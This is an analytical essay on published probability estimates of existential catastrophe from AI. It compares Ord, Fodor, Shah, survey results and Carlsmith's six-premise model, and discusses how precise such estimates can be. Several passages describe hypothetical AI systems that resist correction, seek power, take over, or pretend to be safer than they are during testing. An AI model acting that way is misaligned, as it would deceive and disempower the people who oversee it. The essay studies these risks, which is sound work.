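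Bostrom based his 25% partly on a review of these dangers and partly on indirect arguments. One is that nobody has found signs of an alien civilisation, so there must be at least one step that almost nothing gets past between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads through space. Humans are already through that step if it is the origin of life, but if it is still ahead of us, most civilisations at our stage destroy themselves or stop developing. Bostrom concluded that we can learn little about our future from this argument, because biologists knew of enough improbable steps in our past to explain the lack of signs.

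Another indirect argument is that humanity's long survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only look back on a history in which their ancestors survived. Bostrom also suspected that films and novels distort people's sense of what is plausible. Many stories are about heroes defeating an invasion and hardly any are about everyone suddenly dying, so sudden extinction may seem more far-fetched than it is.

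These considerations give some reason to avoid a very low estimate, but Bostrom attached no numbers to them and did not show how they lead to 25% instead of 5% or 60%. He called the figure his subjective opinion.

In July 2008 Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg handed out an informal questionnaire at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The participants were mainly academic experts on various catastrophic risks, not philosophers in particular. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19% from all causes and 5% from superintelligent AI (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*).

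They seem to have thought that an AI disaster large enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. Their median probability was 5% both for AI killing at least a billion people and for AI causing human extinction. For nuclear war, the medians were 10% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction, and for the worst natural pandemic they were 5% and 0.05%.

Sandberg and Bostrom recommended taking the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, though some people may have left a box blank to mean zero. Counting those blanks as zeros would have lowered the medians. They also didn't report how many people had answered.

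Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risk* (2013) that estimates of 10–20% for total existential risk this century were "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue", though he acknowledged that they relied heavily on subjective judgement. His footnote gave as examples the 19% from the conference and a figure from the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change. The Stern Review assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% over a century, and used this figure to weight future costs and benefits. Aird (2020) compiled a database of existential risk estimates but left this figure out because it was not meant as an estimate.

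Two Oxford philosophers later estimated total risk. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by about 2120 at one in six, and William MacAskill put the chance of one in the 21st century at 1%. These periods differ from Leslie's, so the last column below gives each figure as a 100-year risk, assuming the risk is the same every year.

| Source | Event | Stated figure | Implied risk over 100 years |
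|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie, article, 1996 | Extinction | 40% within 500 years | 10% |
| Leslie, book, 1996 | Extinction | 30% or more within 500 years | 7% or more |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Existential catastrophe | 25% or more, no deadline | No conversion possible |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Extinction | 19% by 2100 | 20% |
| MacAskill, 2019–20 | Existential catastrophe | 1% in the 21st century | 1.2% |
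| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | One in six by 2120 | 17% |

Leslie's 40% implies a lower risk per century than Ord's one in six, even though it is a much higher figure. Ord and MacAskill disagree by a factor of about 14, although they worked at the same university and were estimating nearly the same event.

Ord doesn't expect the risk to stay at one in six per century, which would give humanity only about a 16% chance of lasting ten centuries. He argues that people will either reduce the risk or fall victim to it, and he named his book *The Precipice* after this dangerous period. Over the whole future, he gives humanity about an even chance of avoiding every existential catastrophe and fulfilling its potential, which is compatible with Bostrom's estimate of a 25% or greater risk.

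### How Ord reaches one in ten for AI

Ord puts the chance that "unaligned artificial intelligence" causes an existential catastrophe by about 2120 at one in ten, which is more than half of his total for all existential risks. He says he intends the figure only as an order of magnitude.

Ord describes his method as very rough. He starts from what he takes to be the overall view of experts, which is that there is about a one in two chance that somebody will develop AI agents able to outperform humans at almost every task within the century. He then considers how likely humanity would be to lose control of its future to such agents. If the risk comes only from agents of this kind, his figures imply a one in five chance of catastrophe once they exist:

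1/2 × 1/5 = 1/10

Surveys provide some evidence for the first factor. Ord cites one in which AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2061. In a footnote, he adds that some participants were asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, and they gave 2138. The first answer implies a probability well above one half by 2120, and the second implies one below it. "One in two" is Ord's own reading of these opinions, which don't support a single number. Researchers also have no record of accurate century-long forecasts to show that their opinions are reliable.

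The second factor is almost entirely a matter of judgement. Ord supports it with arguments about how an advanced system might behave. Researchers don't know how to specify human values in a form that a machine can pursue. Under instrumental convergence, a system with almost any wrong goal could have reason to resist correction and to acquire money and computing power. These arguments make loss of control plausible, but they would support a probability of 5% or 50% about as well as they support 20%.

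Most of the uncertainty therefore lies in the second factor, at least for anyone who accepts that such systems may well arrive. Raising the first factor from one half to certainty would only double Ord's result. Someone who thought humanity had a 2% chance of losing control, instead of 20%, would put the risk at 1%. The AI Impacts surveys show that AI researchers now expect human-level systems sooner than they did when Ord wrote, but this is little evidence of whether people will be able to control them.

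Ord also says that his figures draw on more than the arguments in his chapters, because he knows more about the risks than he could fit into a few pages. That is reasonable for someone who has studied a subject for years, but it means readers can't check how he arrived at one in five.

The event is less clear than it first appears. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird lists several things that "unaligned AI" might cover:

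- an AI system that doesn't try to do what its operators want;
- a system that does try but makes a catastrophic mistake;
- a system that faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator;
- a system that pursues what people think they value instead of what they would value on reflection;
- a system that causes harm as a side effect, for example by making nuclear deterrence less stable.

Ord mostly discusses an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions the deliberate misuse of powerful systems and a slow slide into a future in which people have handed most decisions to machines. If his one in ten covers all three, it is his estimate of the total existential risk from AI, but if it covers only the first, his estimate of the total would be higher. His probability of human extinction from unaligned AI must be lower than one in ten, since he also counts permanent disempowerment.

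Ord's estimate has partly shaped other people's. Aird writes that learning Ord's views shifted his own significantly towards them. He also warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen one another's figures or talked at length. Ord started from the opinions of AI researchers, so his estimate and their medians, both close to 10%, are not independent.

### The case for a much lower figure

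James Fodor, who wrote a critical response to *The Precipice* in 2020, put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next century at 0.05%, about 200 times lower than Ord's figure. He divided the catastrophe into four stages and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Stage | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| Somebody develops AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything | 50% |
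| The AI gains enough power to dominate humanity | 10% |
| It has a reason to do so | 10% |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | 10% |

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or 0.05%. Fodor agrees with Ord about when such AI might arrive but disagrees about what would happen next.

Fodor argues that individuals do not gain power through intelligence. Human intelligence has barely changed in 10,000 years, but human power has grown enormously because people cooperate on a larger scale and build on what earlier generations learned. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan took over existing organisations through political or military skill, though they were not the greatest minds of their time. A machine without a body might struggle to inspire the loyalty and fear they relied on.

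Fodor objects that Ord's account of the AI's motives assumes it is designed to maximise a reward. People often settle for what is good enough, or act out of habit, and an AI might do the same. Fodor also thinks scientists might simulate a human brain on a computer before they build a general AI in any other way. People could then teach the simulated mind values much as they teach children.

Fodor argues that an AI's rule need not be permanent, because an intelligent ruler can change its mind. If people can develop values that evolution never gave them, a superintelligent AI needn't pursue its original goals for ever. He accepts that this would not help if everyone were already dead.

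Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to each of these points. He argued that an AI can deal with people through a screen, as humans do, and that if power comes from some quality other than intelligence, future systems may surpass people in that quality too. If an AI were so badly misaligned that it subjugated humanity, he saw less than a 1% chance that its motives would later improve.

Shah agreed that Ord had assumed too much about how AI systems would work, but he thought a different argument succeeded. Researchers mostly aim to build machines that are very good at achieving whatever objective people specify. If they fully succeeded but the objective was badly specified, the result would probably be a disaster, so somebody has to change that aim or find a way to make it safe. Another participant doubted that this showed much about real systems, which are far from perfect at achieving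 their objectives. Neither settled how likely a catastrophe is.

Shah arrived at about 1% using Fodor's four stages. He then changed the second and third stages to allow for many AI systems acting together. He gave a 10% chance that a large fraction of the world's AI systems would both want to take power and be able to. Most of his doubt was about whether they would want to. He multiplied this by an 80% chance that somebody develops such AI and a 99% chance that a takeover would be permanent, which gave about 8%.

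Shah's 8% is about 160 times Fodor's 0.05%, and two disagreements account for nearly all of the difference. Fodor thinks an AI with the power to dominate humanity would probably lack the motive, and one with the motive would probably lack the power, so he lowers his estimate separately for each condition. Shah thinks that systems with the motive would almost certainly have the power. This disagreement accounts for a factor of ten, and their disagreement about how likely a takeover is to be permanent accounts for another factor of ten. Neither mentions a survey or experiment that bears directly on these points.

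Later developments have weakened part of Fodor's case. In 2020 he stressed that AI had succeeded in simple settings, such as Atari games, where a score shows how well the system is doing. Shah bet that within five years systems would work well without a clear measure of success, and in 2023 he pointed to ChatGPT as an example. But this affects only the first stage of Fodor's estimate, the probability that somebody will develop such AI this century. Even if he became certain of that, his total would rise only to 0.1%.

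Fodor asked readers not to take his numbers very seriously. He judged three of the stages "unlikely" and translated that as 10% each. If he had used 20%, the total would have been 0.4%, eight times higher. Still, his figure shows that someone can give AI a good chance of surpassing humans this century and put the risk far below Ord's.

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves so quickly that they soon become vastly more intelligent than people. New ideas in a mature field tend to become harder to find, so it takes ever more research to keep up the same rate of progress. Speeding up one part of a process may achieve little if another part remains slow. Huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady improvements in performance.

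If Thorstad is right, a sudden takeover by a single self-improving system is less likely, and people would have longer to notice and correct problems. His argument counts less against scenarios in which humanity hands over control gradually, or in which many systems only somewhat more capable than people act together, as in Shah's second calculation. In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, Thorstad examines published estimates of existential risk and argues that they are higher than the evidence warrants.

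### A poll that included twenty philosophers

None of these authors claims to speak for philosophers in general. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013. One group, people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, comes somewhat closer to a wider sample of philosophers. The other three were participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and 100 of the most cited authors in AI.

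They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% probability among five outcomes, as in the later AI Impacts surveys, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
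|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 10% | 6% |
| Most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 29% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 31% | 18% |

The two conference groups gave probabilities two to four times as high as the other two did. The overall mean of 18% depends heavily on the people interested in artificial general intelligence, who supplied 72 of the 170 responses. If each group counted equally, the mean would be 14%. The Greek researchers and the most cited authors gave figures close to the mean of 9% that AI Impacts found in 2023 with a similar question.

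The philosophy and theory group's median date for an even chance of machine intelligence was 2048, compared with 2050 for the most cited authors, so the difference in timing does not explain the group's higher probability. Müller and Bostrom describe people in this group as often critical of claims that progress in AI will be easy, but someone can hold that view and still think machine intelligence would be dangerous if it arrived.

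Response rates were much higher in the groups that knew the organisers, so familiarity may have affected who answered. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the other two. The invitation also mentioned that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence, which may have made people who took his concerns seriously more willing to reply.

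Only 20 of the 170 respondents gave philosophy as their main discipline, while 107 gave computer science. Müller and Bostrom reported the results by group, not by discipline, so even the 18% from the philosophy and theory conference is not the philosophers' average answer. The direct estimates come from a few people who chose to write about existential risk, and their opinions may be very different from those of colleagues who study ethics, logic or the history of philosophy. It would therefore be misleading to summarize any of this work as "philosophers think the risk is about 10%".

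The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longstanding critic of AI research and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part. He told the organisers that the questionnaire was biased and that talk of imminent superintelligence was misguided. To check whether other sceptics were missing, Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who hadn't responded, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors. Three replied. Their answers gave no sign that nonrespondents expected machine intelligence to arrive later, but three people are far too few to tell. The comparison covered only the dates, so it doesn't show whether nonrespondents would have given a lower probability of catastrophe.

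## Why give only an order of magnitude?

Ord's estimate of one in ten for AI comes from a table in *The Precipice* that also covers other existential risks. He asks readers not to treat the figures as precise, because they are meant to show "the right order of magnitude", and he warns that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Someone might give only a rough figure because it is good enough, because a more precise one might change with a little more evidence, because the reasoning behind the estimate may be wrong, or because the evidence may not support any single number.

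### What a factor of three covers

A factor of three either side of 10% gives a range from about 3% to 30%. The top is nine times the bottom, so the range spans about one order of magnitude. A reader's comment on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* explains that, on a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between 1% and 10% is 3.16%, and the halfway point between 10% and 100% is 31.6%. Anyone whose credence lies between these will therefore say "10%" if they round to the nearest power of ten.

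An order-of-magnitude estimate is accurate enough to rank very different risks. Ord's estimates run from one in a billion for the smallest risk in his table to one in ten for AI. He gives nuclear war one in a thousand, which covers about 0.03% to 0.3%. Even if his figure for AI were three times too high and his figure for nuclear war three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as dangerous.

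The same caveat makes some of Ord's other comparisons uncertain. He puts unforeseen human-caused risks at one in 30, and a group that includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopias at one in 50. If each estimate could be off by a factor of three either way, their ranges mostly overlap. But these figures aren't powers of ten, so Ord seems to have had a more precise opinion about some risks than "the right order of magnitude" suggests.

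Rough numbers are also normal in work on risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities based on expert judgement. It compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on. Risk managers can't wait for better estimates when doing nothing is also a choice.

Even a rough number is usually clearer than words. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes how the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that success was likely. "About 30%" would have been much harder to misread, and just as modest.

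### How much evidence separates 1% from 10%?

Ord also argues that a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in 100 is not so far from his own estimate of one in ten, since it doesn't take much evidence to move someone from one to the other. In odds, the two views are 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, which differ by a factor of 11. By Bayes' theorem, a person moves from the first to the second when she sees evidence that is 11 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

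Evidence can be measured in bits, where one bit doubles the odds. A factor of 11 is about 3.5 bits, because 2^3.5 is roughly 11. Suppose you draw a coin from a bag of 100, one of which has heads on both sides, and toss it repeatedly. Each head doubles the odds that you have the two-headed coin, because that coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time. The probability that you have it starts at 1% and rises to 7.5% after three heads in a row and 14% after four. The difference between Ord's estimate and his sceptic's is therefore equivalent to between three and four heads in a row.

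The calculation is correct, but it applies equally to higher probabilities. Moving from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds by 9, which takes slightly less evidence than moving from 1% to 10%. If 1% and 10% are close, then so are 10% and 50%, but few people would consider those similar estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

Evidence worth a few bits is also easy to find only when people agree on what it means. People agree on how often a fair coin lands heads, but they have no agreed figure for how much likelier a given observation would be in a world heading for an AI catastrophe. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI specialists' median of 3% were only about 3 bits apart, yet months of discussion didn't close the gap. Ord is right that a modest amount of evidence could reconcile the two views, but the tournament suggests that such evidence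 is hard to find or that people interpret it differently.

### Is a factor of three too confident?

Aird accepts that Ord's figures should be coarse but doubts that they can be even this precise. His first reaction was "Only a factor of 3?!" He suspects that someone could research existential risks for a decade, write a book about them, and still reasonably be unsure of the order of magnitude. He also notes that a high estimate has more room to be too high than too low, since the risk from AI could be a hundred times lower than 10% but can't be a hundred times higher.

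Other people's estimates support Aird's doubt. Fodor's 0.05% and the 1% that Shah first calculated are both well below Ord's range of 3% to 30%. Ord may have good reasons to think such figures are wrong, but anyone who thinks informed critics are even moderately likely to be right needs a wider range.

The dispute may come partly from ambiguity in the caveat. An existential catastrophe will either happen or not, so a 10% credence, unlike an estimate of a building's height, can be three times too low only compared with a better credence, such as the one Ord would hold after learning more. The reader who commented on Aird's post interprets the caveat this way, as a prediction about how far new information could move Ord. Aird replies that this is the claim he finds surprisingly confident. But "could easily" doesn't imply that larger errors are unlikely, so Ord may have meant only that an error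 of a factor of three wouldn't surprise him.

If the caveat is about future changes of mind, a threefold rise and a threefold fall can't be equally likely. A consistent person doesn't expect her credence to rise or fall on average, since otherwise she should change it now. Suppose someone at 10% expects another year of study to take her to either 30% or 3.3%. She must give the rise a 25% chance and the fall a 75% chance, because 0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 3.3% is 10%. If she thinks the two are equally likely, her estimate should already be above 10%.

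### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, gave a different reason to distrust exact figures. Suppose a scientific report concludes that the chance of some catastrophe is one in a billion. The report's figure assumes that its own argument is sound, and arguments sometimes contain mistakes. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. Then

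P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The report provides only P(X given A), the chance of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Ord and his co-authors suppose that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The last part of the formula is then one in a million, so the total is about one in a million too, a thousand times higher than the report's figure. Refining the calculation wouldn't help, because the chance of a flawed argument would keep the total at one in a million even if the report's figure were zero.

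One in a thousand is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they checked all of them as closely as the top journals do, and many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. They also cite a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

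Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Before physicists started running one at Brookhaven National Laboratory, an influential analysis put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below about two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so if each had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. The analysis did contain a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was even lower than the original, so the flaw didn't mean that the collider was dangerous, but the experts who relied on the analysis hadn't known that.

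*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a more extreme figure from a talk in Oxford, where the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. That may follow from the physics, but nobody can be sure enough of a physical argument to treat the chance of a mistake as negligible compared with 10⁻⁴⁰.

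Some small probabilities can still be trusted. Lotteries depend on probabilities below one in a million, which are reliable because people understand the draw and have tested it many times. Several independent arguments for the same conclusion also make a small probability more credible. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1%.

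For AI, the floor matters most for very low estimates. If Fodor thought there was a 10% chance that his four-stage argument was badly wrong, and that the risk would be 5% in that case, his overall estimate would be 0.9 × 0.05% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.55%, eleven times his stated 0.05%. The superforecasters' 0.38% doesn't need the same correction if they meant it as their overall credence, which should already allow for the chance that their reasoning is mistaken.

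The argument does less to explain why Ord's 10% is so coarse. Ord and colleagues say that allowing for error might change a moderately high estimate from 10% to 10.001%. That assumes the original argument is very reliable, which few people would say of the arguments about AI. Someone who derives 10% from an argument with an even chance of being wrong should have an overall credence of 5.5% if she would otherwise say 1%, or 20% if she would otherwise say 30%. Nearly any mistake in an estimate of one in a billion means that the true risk is higher, but a mistake in an estimate of 10% could easily be in either direction. That is a reason to give a wide range, but not to raise or lower the number.

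### Beliefs without a single number

Some philosophers think that even a perfect reasoner shouldn't always have an exact credence. Peter Walley argued that beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence, and James Joyce called imprecise credences "the proper response to unspecific evidence".

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) rejects this view but gives an example that shows its appeal. A stranger approaches you on the street and pulls three things out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object will be toothpaste? It would be strange to insist on 54%, and thinking longer wouldn't help, since the evidence doesn't seem to support any exact number. The evidence about AI catastrophe is richer, but it consists of arguments, analogies and other people's opinions,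 and nobody knows exactly how to weigh those either.

Elga objects that people with imprecise credences can't make sensible decisions. Suppose your credence in some claim H ranges from 10% to 80%. Somebody tells you that he is about to offer you two bets, one straight after the other, and that you will learn nothing new about H in between:

- Bet A: you lose $10 if H is true and win $15 if it is false.
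- Bet B: you win $15 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false.

If you take both bets, you gain $5 whatever happens. A person with an exact credence will always want at least one of them, because Bet A is favourable below 60% and Bet B is favourable above 40%. But your range includes both 10% and 80%. Bet A has an expected gain of $12.50 at 10% and an expected loss of $5 at 80%. Bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 at 10% and an expected gain of $10 at 80%. On a natural rule for imprecise credences, you may refuse any bet with an expected loss at some point in your range, so you may refuse both and miss out on a certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this.

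The problem also affects an order-of-magnitude credence of 3% to 30%. Suppose someone offers you 20 pence for a ticket that pays £1 if H is true, and then offers to sell you an identical ticket for 15 pence. Both prices are within your range, so you may refuse both deals, even though accepting both would guarantee you a 5 pence profit.

A stricter rule could prevent this, such as always betting as if your credence were the midpoint of your range. With a range of 10% to 80%, you would then value a ticket that pays $100 if H is true at exactly $45. Elga points out that this brings back the false exactness that imprecise credences were supposed to avoid.

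Defenders of imprecise credences have answered in several ways. Isaac Levi, who had considered similar cases decades earlier, accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets, because she need not base two separate decisions on the same probability. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, another reply to Elga, stresses that a single probability poorly represents someone who is truly agnostic.

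A more practical answer is to plan ahead. You know that both bets are coming and that refusing both is certain to leave you worse off than taking both, so you can decide before you start that if you turn down Bet A, you will take Bet B. The drawback is that your decision about Bet B then depends on what you did about Bet A, though your opinion of H hasn't changed. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, shows that an acceptable rule can solve Elga's puzzle, but also constructs a more elaborate puzzle that is harder to escape. The dispute continues, and Grilo (2026), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, recently reposted Elga's paper on a forum and strongly agreed with it.

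Elga's argument makes it risky to treat a range as permission to decline any decision that falls within it, but it doesn't show that the number a person gives for AI risk means anything beyond its first digit. Elga describes perfectly rational people, and he leaves open the possibility that two of them could hold different exact credences on the same evidence, so a critic who says 4% and a pessimist who says 20% could both meet his standard.

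Someone who says "about 10%" may have an imprecise credence, or an exact best guess that they expect to change. The round number doesn't show which, since survey answers tend to cluster at round values for other reasons too. Ord's figure looks more like the second. He multiplies single probabilities to reach it, and he puts the total of all existential risks at one in six, which someone working only with ranges would have no reason to choose.

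*Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) recommends that people with unstable best guesses give the unrounded number and say how far they would expect it to move if they thought about it for longer. For example, someone who gives a 12% chance of the United Nations declaring a famine in South Sudan might add that five more hours of work would probably shift the estimate by 6 percentage points. If they rounded this to 10% instead, listeners wouldn't know whether they meant exactly 10%, and anyone who used the figure in a calculation would start with an error of one sixth.

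### What forecasters lose by rounding

Rounding doesn't reduce accuracy if the finer digits are noise. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a given date. The forecasters were volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a research team competing in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence agency.

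The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin, and compared the Brier scores before and after. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. A higher Brier score means lower accuracy. The table gives the increase in the score for the median question, with the mean over all questions in brackets.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
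|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.2% (1.9%) | 7.3% (11.8%) | 22.1% (31.4%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.2% (0.5%) | 3.6% (5.9%) | 9.9% (15.0%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 2.4% (3.3%) | 11.0% (17.8%) | 30.1% (48.6%) |
| Superforecasters | 10.2% (40.4%) | 54.7% (236.1%) | 141.7% (562.0%) |

Superforecasters lost the most accuracy from rounding because their original forecasts contained the most information. The percentage increases in their scores look dramatic partly because their original scores were so low. If a superforecaster says 2% and the event doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to one of seven bins changes 2% to 7% and raises her score to about 0.005, which is more than twelve times as high but still very good.

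These results are strong evidence against the common belief that subjective forecasts can support only a few broad categories, but they don't justify decimal places. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of 5%, and the average superforecaster's answers supported about 11 bins, each about 9 percentage points wide.

The findings are more mixed at the low end of the scale, where most estimates of AI risk lie. For forecasts between 0% and 14%, rounding to 7% made the superforecasters' median score 32% worse. For forecasters as a whole, it improved the median score by 0.5%, or by 7.5% under the log score. The log score heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong, and rounding moves forecasts away from extremes such as 0%. Rounding can apparently improve forecasts when they are overconfident, although Lewis argues that it can't reliably improve forecasts that contain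 any information. One in twenty respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 0%, so overconfidence could also affect estimates of AI risk.

The lowest of seven equal bins also groups 0.1%, 1% and 10% together, whereas orders of magnitude keep them apart. niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, argues that researchers should measure precision in the logarithm of the odds. In percentage points, 96% is about as far from 99.99999% as 51% is from 55%, but the difference in confidence is much larger between the first two.

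niplav added random noise to forecasts' log odds, instead of rounding the forecasts, and checked how much noise made their scores noticeably worse. The forecasts came from four sources, including the Good Judgment Project and Metaculus. If the code uses natural logarithms, as is standard, scores became noticeably worse when the noise could change the odds by up to a factor of about two in either direction. For a 10% forecast, that is a range of about 5% to 18%, which is only a little finer than an order of magnitude. This is weak evidence, because niplav chose the cut-off for "noticeably worse" by hand and describes the methods as "shaky heuristics".

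It is much less clear that any of these findings apply to forecasts about the next century. People in the Good Judgment Project made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and a century is about 480 times as long. The benefit of precision in the data didn't depend on very short deadlines, but Friedman and colleagues say the results can't describe forecasts made several years ahead.

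Unlike people estimating AI risk, the forecasters could also learn from their mistakes, because they answered many questions and found out how each one ended. Those who answered more questions made more informative distinctions, although the researchers couldn't tell how much of this was due to practice and how much to having more data on them. An hour of training in probability also helped. Anyone who estimates existential risk can get such training, but nobody has ever had a forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100 scored. The study therefore gives people a reason to keep their finer judgements, but it doesn't show that a 12% estimate of AI risk is any better than a 10% one.

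Exact numbers may still make guesses sound like measurements. A listener who hears "12.4%" may reasonably assume that the speaker has data. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) used survey experiments with national security professionals to test whether precise probabilities bias the people who use them, and reports results "contrary to conventional wisdom". But those professionals handle uncertain reports for a living, and newspaper readers may interpret p(doom) figures differently.

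### Rounding 3% and 4%

Rounding to a power of ten can make similar beliefs look very different. The dividing line between 1% and 10% is 3.16%, so someone with a credence of 4% reports "10%" and someone with a credence of 3% reports "1%". Their reports differ by a factor of ten, but their odds differ by only a third, and less than half a bit of evidence would move one person to the other's view. Someone with a credence of 30% also reports "10%", although about 3.4 bits separate them from the person at 4%.

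Rounding to the nearest power of ten would badly distort the tournament's results. The AI specialists' median of 3% would become 1%, and the general existential-risk experts' median of 4.75% would become 10%. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% would also become 1%, because the cutoff between 0.1% and 1% is 0.316%. The eightfold difference between superforecasters and AI specialists would disappear, and the small difference between the two groups of experts would become tenfold.

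The case for coarse credences doesn't require this kind of rounding. A person who is confident only to within a factor of three can say "3%, but it could easily be 1% or 9%". If another says "4%, but it could easily be 1.3% or 12%", readers can see that the two nearly agree.

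## Does building an estimate out of steps make it more exact?

Ord reached his one in ten for AI by multiplying two rough factors. Other authors divide the catastrophe into more steps, estimate each one and multiply the results. The product of several rough numbers is usually rougher than any one of them, even though it looks more exact than a bare "about 5%" because readers can see every number that went into it. The steps are useful because they let readers find out what two people disagree about when their totals differ by a factor of a hundred.

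### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work among other causes. The report examines one route to existential catastrophe, in which people lose control of AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have.

The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls them APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. His argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gives each a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true.

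| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
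| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's main doubt about the second premise is that collections of specialised systems might do the same work without planning or strategic awareness. He finds the third especially hard to judge. Developers might train away most of the power-seeking they can observe, and tests before release should reveal many problems. But a system might pretend to be safer than it is, or a company might knowingly deploy a risky system to keep up with its rivals.

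For the fourth premise, he expects smaller accidents to give people some warning. He gives the fifth only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would fall far short of ending human control.

The 5% covers only catastrophes in which all six premises are true. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for other cases of power-seeking, such as systems that people release by accident. He leaves out catastrophes in which humans misuse AI, so his figure isn't an estimate of the total existential risk from AI.

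In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. He left the percentages for the individual premises unchanged, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about. Small increases in the first five, from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40% to 74, 91, 46, 74 and 46%, would have been enough to raise the product to 10%.

### How errors grow when you multiply

Lowering all six of Carlsmith's probabilities by ten percentage points reduces the product from 5.1% to 1.6%. Raising them all by ten points, with the last one capped at 100%, increases it to 12.7%. Few people could say whether their credence in one of these premises was 40% or 50%, yet shifting every premise by that much in either direction gives an eightfold range in the product.

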